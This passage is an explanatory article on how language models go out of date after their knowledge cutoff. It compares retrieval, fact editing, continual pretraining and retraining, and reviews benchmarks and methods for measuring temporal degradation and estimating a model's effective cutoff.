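# How language models go out of date, and whether to update them by continual pretraining, retrieval or retraining from scratch

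## Why language models have a cutoff date and how they can be updated

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web. The developer has to stop collecting text before training can finish, and the date when collection stops is the model's knowledge cutoff. The training data contains little or no text from after that date. A model with a January cutoff may still be in use the following December, and unless someone supplies newer information, its answers about the months in between are guesses. Researchers call the drop in performance on newer text and questions temporal degradation. Developers and users can bring a model up to date in several ways. These differ greatly in cost, and some of them damage abilities the model already had.

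A model's knowledge gets thinner as events approach its cutoff date. People go on writing about an event for years, so a model trained soon afterward has seen only the first few reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns users in *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* that a model's knowledge is solid on well-covered topics but "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche".

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

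Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are roughly one word long. Other languages often need more tokens per word. For example, the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers splits into 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The network's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities. Most of them are weights, and people often call all of them "weights". Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion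 parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Training sets those numbers. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text and, at each position, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss at that position. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability shrinks. For a text of *T* tokens, the average next-token loss is

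$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position *t*. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, then moves on to more text. Facts get into the weights as a by-product. A model that gives "Virginia Woolf" a high probability after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" has a lower loss than one that does not. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or to dates, so a statement that was correct in 2015 and one that is correct today count equally.

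Perplexity is the same quantity on a more readable scale, the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Suppose a model reads a four-token sentence and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the four losses are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead a name that became common only after the cutoff, and the model gives it a probability of 1/2048, the average loss doubles to 2.77 and the perplexity rises to 16, although the predictions for the other three tokens have not changed.

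Perplexity can mislead when comparing an old model with its successor, because it is an average per token and so depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Jurafsky and Martin advise using it mainly to compare models that share a tokenizer. Continual pretraining usually keeps the tokenizer, but a model trained from scratch may well use a different one.

### How developers train a model, and why its weights then stay fixed

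The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast corpus. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. For example, when OpenAI's researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference optimisation, they train it to favour the better of two responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from pretraining,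 while much of its behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, comes from post-training. Updating the model later with more next-token training on web pages causes trouble because it changes the same weights that post-training has already shaped.

Using a model after release does not train it. A user's prompt changes the text that the model conditions on and the network's temporary internal activity, but not the weights. A user can explain a new law in a conversation and get sensible answers about it, but the explanation is lost when the conversation ends, and the next user starts from the same weights.

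Commercial developers generally keep a model's weights fixed after release, although they could in principle keep training it while people use it. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind an existing model name and to release any updated version under a new name. The safety classifiers and other software around the model may still change. Fixed weights are useful to customers, who test their products against a particular model and could have those products broken by an unannounced change. But a fixed version becomes more out of date the longer it stays in service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name.

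### What changes after the cutoff

Some facts stop being true, as when a company replaces its chief executive or a regulator withdraws a drug. The model still gives the old answer a high probability because many training documents supported it and the weights don't record when a fact expires. The old answer also remains correct for questions about the past. Someone who asks who ran the company in 2023 wants the former executive's name, so a good update has to change what the model says about the present without changing what it says about the past.

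New events and entities, such as an election held or a drug approved after the cutoff, pose a different problem. The weights contain no answer about them, either outdated or correct. The model should look up the answer or reply that it has no information. Otherwise, it will probably generate a plausible but unsupported answer.

Vocabulary and subject matter shift too. Few documents written before 2020 contained the phrase "social distancing", but within a few months of that year it was common. Such shifts make a model's predictions slightly worse at many positions in a text, even where they don't depend on a particular fact, so the effect is easier to see in perplexity than in a quiz about current affairs. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists new linguistic usages, along with new knowledge and events, as reasons why no training corpus can be complete.

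Much of what a model has learned never goes out of date. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping a model current as renewing outdated facts while retaining those that time does not affect. An update can fail at either task, and testing only the new facts will not show whether the model has lost facts that are still true.

Where a deployed model gives professional advice, expired facts are the most dangerous of these changes, because the wrong answer looks just like a right one. In medicine, the advice may follow a guideline that a professional body has since revised. The benchmark *MedKIT* (2026) includes 283 updates from 2025 onward in 48 weekly batches, or about six a week, and these are only the changes its builders chose to include. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) lists regulations among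 the things that change every day, and a model that cites a repealed rule may give the answer a competent lawyer would have given a year earlier. Errors in software are a little easier to catch, because code that calls a deleted function usually fails at once, but code that relies on an old version with a known security flaw may run normally.

### The ways to update a model

Retrieval augmentation changes only the model's input. For each question, a program searches a collection of documents, selects the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An assistant that calls a web search engine works on the same principle. The method needs no access to the weights, so anyone who controls the prompt can use it, including a customer of a proprietary model. Staying current then depends on updating the document collection, but according to *RAG or Learning?*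 (2026), most retrieval methods assume that this collection is largely static.

Small changes to a model's weights can update particular facts. One option is to fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, such as questions about the changed facts with their new answers. Another is knowledge editing, which *MINED* (2025) describes as a way to correct outdated or inaccurate information "without full retraining". Many editing methods take a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object (a company, "chief executive", a name) and change selected weights so that the model gives the new object when prompted with the subject and relation. Real documents rarely come in that form, as *EvoEdit* (2025) points out. It adds that most editing methods are meant for a single round of changes, whereas a deployed model needs repeated rounds.

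Continual pretraining, which some papers call continued pretraining, resumes next-token training on newer text. It normally adjusts all the weights, and it doesn't require a list of the facts that have changed, because the new documents contain them. That makes it the natural choice when there are too many changes to list, or when language and subject matter have shifted along with the facts. The term "fine-tuning" causes more confusion. Jurafsky and Martin use it for any further training of a pretrained model, including continual pretraining, while people who compare update methods usually reserve it for training on a small, selected set of examples.

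To retrain from scratch, a developer trains a new model from random weights on old and new text together, then repeats all of post-training. Chen and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive and impractical for frequent updates. That is true for most organisations, and for anyone who only wants fresher knowledge. But a laboratory that was already going to build a larger or better model gets a later cutoff from the same training run.

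| Way to update | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval augmentation | The input; no weights | Anyone who controls the prompt |
| Fine-tuning or editing of single facts | A few weights, or many by a small amount | The developer; users of open weights; customers where the developer sells fine-tuning |
| Continual pretraining | Normally all the weights | The developer; users of open weights with enough computing power |
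| Retraining from scratch | Everything: a new model replaces the old one | In practice, developers with a full corpus and a very large budget |

The last column depends on whether the developer has published the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. People can use a proprietary model only through an app or a programming interface, so customers can train it only if the developer offers that as a service. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve version of that service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. A customer who relies on the self-serve platform will then have to use retrieval or wait for OpenAI's next model.

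### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

Any method that changes the weights can also damage what they already encode. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier knowledge or skills caused by training on new data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces the study of this problem back at least to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Forgetting happens because the same weights contribute to predictions about many subjects. Training on this year's news changes those weights to lower the loss on that news. If the new data contains no organic chemistry, the loss does not rise when the model gets worse at organic chemistry.

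Researchers describe this as a tradeoff between plasticity, the ability to learn new material, and stability, the ability to retain old material. Larger changes to the weights teach the model more but also make it forget more.

Replay, which some researchers call rehearsal, is the most direct remedy. The developer mixes some of the older training data into the new data, so that forgetting raises the loss and training pushes back against it. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise becomes

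$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on the new text, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the average loss on the replayed text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old material counts. In continual pretraining, the developer usually controls this balance through the share of old text in the mixture. With $\lambda$ at zero there is no replay. Raising it protects more of the old knowledge, but each replayed token takes computation that could have gone to a new one. The choice of old text matters as well. Most replay methods draw it at random or on a fixed schedule, and *When to Review* (2026) objects that this spends effort on material the model would have kept anyway and misses material that it loses quickly.

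Replay can work against an update, because old documents contain expired facts along with lasting ones. For example, replaying a 2022 article that names the company's former chief executive trains the model towards the answer that the update is meant to replace. The original developer can replay the old corpus, but Öncel and colleagues point out that the developers of almost all open-weight models keep theirs closed. Anyone else updating such a model has to replay a substitute, either public text that resembles the original data or text that a model has generated to imitate it.

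## Measuring how much worse models get on newer text

Measurements from 2026 show that current models lose accuracy gradually as the material gets newer, and that the loss begins before the cutoff date. The best-controlled measurement uses software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. Each new version of a library adds some functions, drops others and changes the arguments that a function accepts. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of three Python libraries. The models had to fill in missing calls in real programs, name functions from descriptions, and recall a function's arguments in a given version.

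Functions that had stayed the same across all the versions served as a control. Scores on them were nearly flat from the oldest version to the newest, while scores on functions that had changed fell. For models whose cutoff was between the oldest and newest releases, the drop was 4.8 points before the cutoff and another 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.5's cutoff, December 2025, is later than every version in the test, but its scores on changed functions still fell further behind those on unchanged ones as the versions got newer. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that scores depend on how much code people had written for a version by the time of training. Few programs yet use a version released shortly before the cutoff, even though it is within the training period.

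Larger models did better overall but declined just as fast. The three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 35 to 397 billion parameters, produced nearly parallel curves. Letting a model reason at length before answering also barely changed the trend. For GPT-5.1, the gap between its scores on unchanged and changed functions in the PyTorch library grew from 7.5 points at the oldest version to 24.8 at the newest without reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool and stated the required library version in every prompt, it never ran a search in 16,444 questions.

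Accuracy on medical questions declines in a similar way. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from clinical guidelines that a professional body had revised. Each question offers the current advice, the superseded advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines have had more time to collect citations and so appear more often in training data. Their evidence is weaker than the library results because the questions for each year concern different guidelines, and there is no unchanged advice for comparison.

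An out-of-date model may also deny that something new exists. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models spot citations of nonexistent papers in reference lists. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two other models wrongly flagged genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them published after the models' cutoffs, at rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher than for older papers. Rewording the prompt changed the rate on recent papers by 10 to 37 points, so the exact size of the rise means little.

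### Comparing a stale model with an up-to-date one

If a model scores worse on this year's news than on last year's, its training data may be out of date, or this year's news may be harder to predict. One way to tell these apart is to train a second model on data that includes the newer period and test both models on the same documents. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Mind the Gap* (2021). Their models had 287 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, but their design is still the clearest way to isolate the effect of time.

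They trained the stale model only on documents up to September 2017. The control had the same architecture, but its training set included documents from 2018 and 2019. The researchers built that set by working backwards from the end of 2019, leaving out the test documents, until it was the same size as the stale model's. Both models then predicted the same 24,000 test documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019.

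| Corpus | Control's perplexity | Stale model's perplexity | Increase | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, a public news collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews, a larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Much of the difference between the corpora comes from how much recent text the control was trained on, shown in the last column. The control's advantage grows with that amount, so the 16% for CustomNews isn't a general rate at which models go out of date. The researchers calculated perplexity per word so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. They also compared the two models month by month, because some months have longer documents, which raise the perplexity of both.

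A percentage rise in perplexity sounds larger than the rise in loss behind it. Since perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, the ratio of two perplexities depends only on the difference between the losses:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{stale}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{control}}} = e^{\,L_{\text{stale}} - L_{\text{control}}}$$

On CustomNews, the control's average loss per word was ln 18.38, or 2.911, and the stale model's was ln 21.33, or 3.060. The difference of 0.149 is a 5% rise in loss but a 16% rise in perplexity, because $e^{0.149}$ is 1.16. When the rise in loss is small, it approximately equals the fractional rise in perplexity, so a rise of 0.06 means about 6% more perplexity. This approximation fails for large rises, since a rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

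The average rise in perplexity understates how much worse the model got on some words. Perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. It rose more slowly on common nouns, but they contributed most to the overall rise because there are so many of them. The stale model was bad at predicting names such as "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi", which were much more prominent in the news of 2018 and 2019 than before.

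Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were frequent in the test documents but absent or much rarer in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The stale model's perplexity was 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. The second time, it fell to 76 if the first mention was still in the model's context, because the model could copy the word. If the first mention was too far back, perplexity was above 2,700. Even a stale model can therefore predict a new name much better once the name is in its input, which is what retrieval relies on.

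The gap widened steadily over the two test years. To look further back, the researchers trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, ending the training period six months earlier each time, as far back as September 2012. The earlier the training period ended, the higher the perplexity on the 2018–2019 documents. They found the same pattern in German news, where the stale model's perplexity was 15% above the control's.

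They then tried a bigger model and a model that kept learning. The bigger stale model, with 448 million parameters, had lower perplexity than the original stale model but fell behind at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller, up-to-date control had lower perplexity than the bigger stale model. A 60% difference in size would be weak evidence about today's models on its own, but the Qwen3.5 models' curves are also parallel, at a thousand times the scale.

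Continued learning helped more. In dynamic evaluation, the model works through documents in date order, predicting each one and then training on it for a few steps before moving to the next. This removed about a fifth of the gap on both news collections. On scientific abstracts, it reduced perplexity from 23.07 to 20.98, lower than the control's. Perplexity fell by 40% on the 287 newly frequent words, compared with 1% on news text overall. Updating only the bias terms, which make up 198,000 of the 287 million parameters, worked almost as well as updating all of them. But the updated model got worse at predicting text from before 2018, especially the oldest text.

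Perplexity alone doesn't show whether users would notice the decline. The researchers therefore tested models whose training text ended in different years on 438 questions, such as "Who was the prime minister in Canada on 8 June 2019?" Accuracy fell substantially as the training text got older. But when the question came with a news article containing the answer, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on 2009 news as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

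### How the decline varies by task

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues measured the effect on eight practical tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. Like Lazaridou and colleagues, they kept the test set fixed and changed the date of the training data, with equal amounts of data for each period.

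In one of their tasks, a model had to tell from a single tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. After fine-tuning on tweets from 2015, it scored 91.4 on other tweets from 2015 and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a drop of 43 points. (The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) A model fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 scored 78.0 on the same 2020 test, so about 30 of the 43 points come from out-of-date training data and the other 13 from a harder test. The balance of parties also changed, with Republican tweets outnumbering Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse in 2020.

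Scores on other tasks fell much more slowly. Luu and colleagues fitted a line to each task's scores to find the average loss for each period separating the training and test data. The loss was 7.7 points for identifying politicians' parties from tweets, 5.5 for identifying which of three news organisations had published an article, about 1 for sorting names in tweets into people, places and organisations, and 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. These rates are only roughly comparable because the periods range from one year for tweets to two for news. Even so, the rates for the two tasks that used tweets differed about eightfold, so a general figure for how fast models age would be of little use to someone running one particular application.

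The researchers also tested whether continual pretraining could make up for old labels. They trained GPT-2 further on unlabelled text from the test period, then fine-tuned it on the old labelled examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 on labelled examples from the test period.

| Task and test period | Old labels only | Old labels, after continual pretraining on newer text | Labels from the test period |
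|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party, 2020 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Publisher of a news article, 2015–2016 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| Type of scientific term, 2010–2016 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Conference that accepted a paper, 2018–2020 | 72.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 |

On the first two tasks, continual pretraining recovered less than a tenth of the loss, probably because unlabelled tweets can teach a model new vocabulary but not which party now uses it. The gain on scientific terms was larger, but it came from practice on scientific writing of any date, since continual pretraining on papers from 1980 to 1999 produced almost the same score, 66.4. The date did matter on the conference task, where newer papers closed the whole gap and older ones lowered the score to 68.8.

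These results suggest that anyone running a classifier may gain more from new labels than from a newer base model. They are much weaker evidence about whether continual pretraining can teach an assistant new facts, because the model was small and the extra training used only about 330 million tokens, far fewer than in later benchmarks of continual pretraining such as TiC-LM.

Models also do worse on text older than their training data. The model fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 scored just 45.8 on those from 2015. This causes problems when developers judge an updated model by an old test. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with the One Billion Word Benchmark, a set of sentences from a 2011 collection of news that researchers long used to compare language models. They trained three otherwise identical models, one each on web pages collected in 2013,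 2016 and 2020. The later the pages, the worse the model's perplexity on the benchmark. Three small models are weak evidence, and web crawls from different years differ in more than their date, but the result agrees with what Luu and colleagues found. A worse score on old news after an update may mean only that the model is now fitted to newer text, not that it has forgotten something useful.

### Daily Oracle: questions made from each day's news

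Both of these designs require training several models, which only the laboratories can do with a commercial assistant. Outsiders can instead ask finished models a long series of questions tied to specific dates. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) does this with Daily Oracle, a set of questions built from the websites of five US news organisations. Its analysis covers 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

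A language model writes the questions. Each day, the program selects six articles, three at random and three from the day's most covered stories. The model summarises what is new in each article, then writes two yes-or-no questions, one with each answer, and two multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Another step scores every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. Questions that score at least 13 out of 14 go into the benchmark. One of them asked how Uber and Lyft would respond if new rules on drivers' pay became law in Minnesota. The article reported that they would leave the market.

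The average accuracy of eight models on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the beginning of the five years to 50.7% at the end, about the same as guessing. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. The table gives results for three of the models. The last two columns show the average change from one year to the next as a percentage of the earlier year's accuracy.

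| Model and cutoff | Question type | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Yearly change before cutoff | Yearly change after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | True or false | 81.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% | −4.8% | −12.4% |
| | Multiple choice | 76.9% | 74.3% | 61.8% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | True or false | 69.7% | 60.4% | 56.9% | −5.8% | −2.0% |
| | Multiple choice | 70.6% | 66.8% | 51.6% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
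| Llama 3 8B, March 2023 | True or false | 65.1% | 62.4% | 57.0% | −2.0% | −6.5% |
| | Multiple choice | 52.4% | 50.7% | 47.0% | −2.2% | −1.3% |

Dai and colleagues describe a gradual decline before the cutoff and a rapid one after it. GPT-4's multiple-choice results fit that description well, but its true-or-false results show the reverse. Across the five models with a known cutoff, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of ten such comparisons. Performance clearly fell overall, but there is no clear evidence of a sharp break at the cutoff, which agrees with the newer results on medical guidelines.

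Some of the lowest scores come from refusals. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored 36% on true-or-false questions in 2024, well below chance, partly because it often refused to predict the future and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. That is defensible for a forecasting benchmark, though a deployed assistant is often right to refuse. Accuracy still fell over time when the researchers excluded refusals.

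They then gave the models news articles along with the questions. For each question, they used a keyword search to find the five most relevant articles published before the event, and varied how recent these articles could be. Mixtral improved as the articles got newer, and its accuracy dropped as soon as the questions moved past the date of the latest available article. But Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did worse with retrieval than without it. Irrelevant articles may have distracted a model that already knew the background. In every case, accuracy still declined over time.

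Finally, Dai and colleagues gave the models the article each question came from. This turns forecasting into reading comprehension, and the accuracy of most models rose to around 90%. Most still did slightly worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that outdated models handle new text less well even when it contains the answer, and so need continual pretraining. The evidence for that inference is weak, because they had no up-to-date model as a control and the later questions may just have been harder. Lazaridou and colleagues did have such a control and found no difference in reading comprehension, although their models were only a year apart.

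### Other reasons why scores fall

Without a control, the hardest explanation to rule out is that the questions became more difficult. Daily Oracle switched from using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write its questions to using GPT-4o and a smaller version of it after September 2024. The accuracy of all the tested models also began to fall faster around September 2021, whatever their own cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suspect that training data contains too much text from before that date, and that websites later began to block crawlers. But September 2021 is also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which summarised the articles and filtered the questions, so the questions may have changed at that point.

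The filter is not very reliable either. Four people who checked 60 of the questions hardly agreed at all on whether anyone could have answered them before the article appeared. Dai and colleagues also repeated the test with true-or-false questions that people had submitted to forecasting websites, and found no clear trend. They blame poor questions and a changing mix of topics. They may well be right, but the difference in results also shows how much the choice of questions affects the curve.

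Puzzles are a useful comparison because their answers don't go out of date. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 255 puzzles from a website where people post puzzles for each other. All nine did worse on the 56 puzzles posted in May and June 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, with drops ranging from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for xAI's Grok 4.7. The older puzzles and their solutions may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the older scores, or the recent puzzles may be harder.

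The cutoff alone cannot explain the pattern. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also scored lower on the newest puzzles, even though their stated cutoffs in June 2026 place those puzzles within their training period. With only 56 new puzzles, three of the nine drops are clearly larger than chance would produce, and two of those three were for models with the June cutoff. Sharma and colleagues do not treat the result as a measurement of either effect.

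Forecasting an event is also a different task from recalling it. A model can answer a Daily Oracle question about an event before its cutoff from memory if its training data covered the event. After the cutoff it has to predict, and even a fully up-to-date model cannot know what will happen the next day. Part of the drop in accuracy after the cutoff therefore reflects how unpredictable events are.

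Newer training text can still improve the predictions. Öncel and colleagues wrote questions in the style of Daily Oracle from web pages published after their training text ended, so no model could have read the answers. Continual pretraining raised the scores of five of the six models and slightly lowered that of the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B. The average gain across all six was 0.028 in F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Knowing the recent background evidently helps a little with guessing what comes next. To test whether a model has learned the news in its new training text, the developer needs separate questions about events that the text covers.

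## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge stops

Several of these tests compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff, so they depend on the cutoff date its developer publishes. But a single date describes a large training set poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports that the company's crawler collected web pages until about May 2026 and that the company last acquired training data on August 6. The latest data may be examples for post-training, which teach a model little about the news. A customer who took August 6 as the cutoff would expect the model to know about events from roughly three more months, which its training data probably barely covers.

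Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, the end of its training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is sometimes earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a third-party catalogue, *Premium museum expansion · Provider catalog*, lists July 2025 as the end of the training data and February 2025 as the reliable cutoff. The labels are easy to mix up. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the catalogue lists January 2026 as the end of the training data and August 2025 as the reliable cutoff, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data.

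| Model | Release | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 19, 2026 | January 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9, 2026 | January 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 12, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 1, 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026 | April 30, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | June 2026 |

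Anthropic published the dates for the two Fable models in *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and those for Opus 5.5 in its *Models overview* and Transparency Hub (2026). The Gemini and Grok dates come from *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), which collected them from the developers' pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than a year out of date when Google released it, while Fable 5.1 was two or three months behind. All four models in Anthropic's current line-up have the same cutoff, June 2026, which may mean that they share a base model. Many developers publish no cutoff date. Jozefiak found one for only 10 of the 20 models on the list in September 2026, and for none from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

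A model's own answer about its cutoff date is unreliable, as Jozefiak warns. Pretraining text doesn't include the date when collection ended, so the model has to guess it from the text unless the developer supplies it in post-training or in the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. The guess is likely to be too early because the training data contains relatively little text about the last few months before the cutoff. The web also contains many statements by older chatbots about their own cutoffs, which a newer model may repeat. Even a correct answer may be copied from the developer's published date, which would add no evidence.

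### Estimating the effective cutoff from old versions of web pages

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model that has a stated cutoff in 2023 but learned the 2022 tax code. The paper calls 2022 the model's effective cutoff for the tax code. A model's effective cutoff for a source is the date of the version of that source that best matches what the model has learned.

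Their method uses about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages. They downloaded each page as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, because a page may briefly have been a redirect or otherwise abnormal, and averaged the rest. Using the same topics every month largely prevents differences in how predictable each month's news is from affecting the results.

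To plot several models on one chart, they rescaled the averages. If $p_m$ is the average perplexity for month *m*, its relative perplexity is

$$r_m = \frac{p_m - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the model's lowest and highest monthly averages. If these are 8 and 10, a month with an average of 8.5 gets 0.25. The month that gets zero is the effective cutoff. The lowest point is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates. The rescaling also hides how much the months differ. A model whose averages ran only from 8.00 to 8.05 would produce a curve just as tall, so anyone using the method should look at the original numbers too.

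The method was easiest to check on three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and it dated them correctly. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in the Pile. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first Llama model, was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. FalconRW's developers had excluded every page of Wikipedia's own site from the training data, but the model still matched versions from around January 2020 because other websites copy Wikipedia's text.

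On *New York Times* articles grouped by publication date, however, the perplexity of the models trained on the Pile rose in early 2020, just when their web data ended. Publishers rarely rewrite old news stories, so few outdated versions exist alongside the latest one. A stated cutoff is therefore more trustworthy for news than for material that people revise in place, such as laws, guidelines and software manuals.

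Larger models had the same effective cutoffs as smaller ones with the same training data. About 100 pages for each month were enough to find the date, while 50 gave noisy curves. The main practical obstacle is that the method needs the probability the model assigns to each token of a text the tester supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but commercial services generally don't provide them.

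### Why the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one

Cheng and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens for copies of their Wikipedia pages, accepted a match if no more than a fifth of its characters differed, and gave each copy the date of the monthly version it most resembled.

Much of the problem came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The date of a crawl is when the crawler fetched a page, which may be years after the page was written. A crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016, often on sites that copied them once and never updated them. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. The developers had added one recent copy of each page, but the data contained many more old copies.

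Developers try to remove repeated text, but their filters miss many copies. FalconRW's data contained two versions of the Qing dynasty page with passages that differed only in their footnote numbers. In C4, another public training set, two copies of the Natalie Portman page differed only in spaces and line breaks. The Adam Sandler page appeared ten times, word for word, in RedPajama's web data.

Removing duplicates can also move the date earlier. The Pile's creators deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the extra copies, the minimum in its perplexity was no longer sharp and came earlier. Developers can therefore make a model more current by repeating the newest version of a source.

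These models are several generations old, and nobody outside the laboratories can repeat the search on the data behind today's commercial models. But Common Crawl, the main source of old copies, is still in use. OpenAI lists it among the training data for GPT-6 Astra, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's training-data summary, notes that it is the only dataset Anthropic describes individually. The recent software tests by Cipollone and colleagues, in which scores fell well before the cutoff, also fit this explanation.

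### Why a model gives an old answer when it has learned the new one

Old copies affect answers as well as perplexity. Most questions don't mention a date, and neither does most of the text a model learns from. A model that fits its training data well will therefore give each answer a probability that reflects all the periods mixed together:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, t)$$

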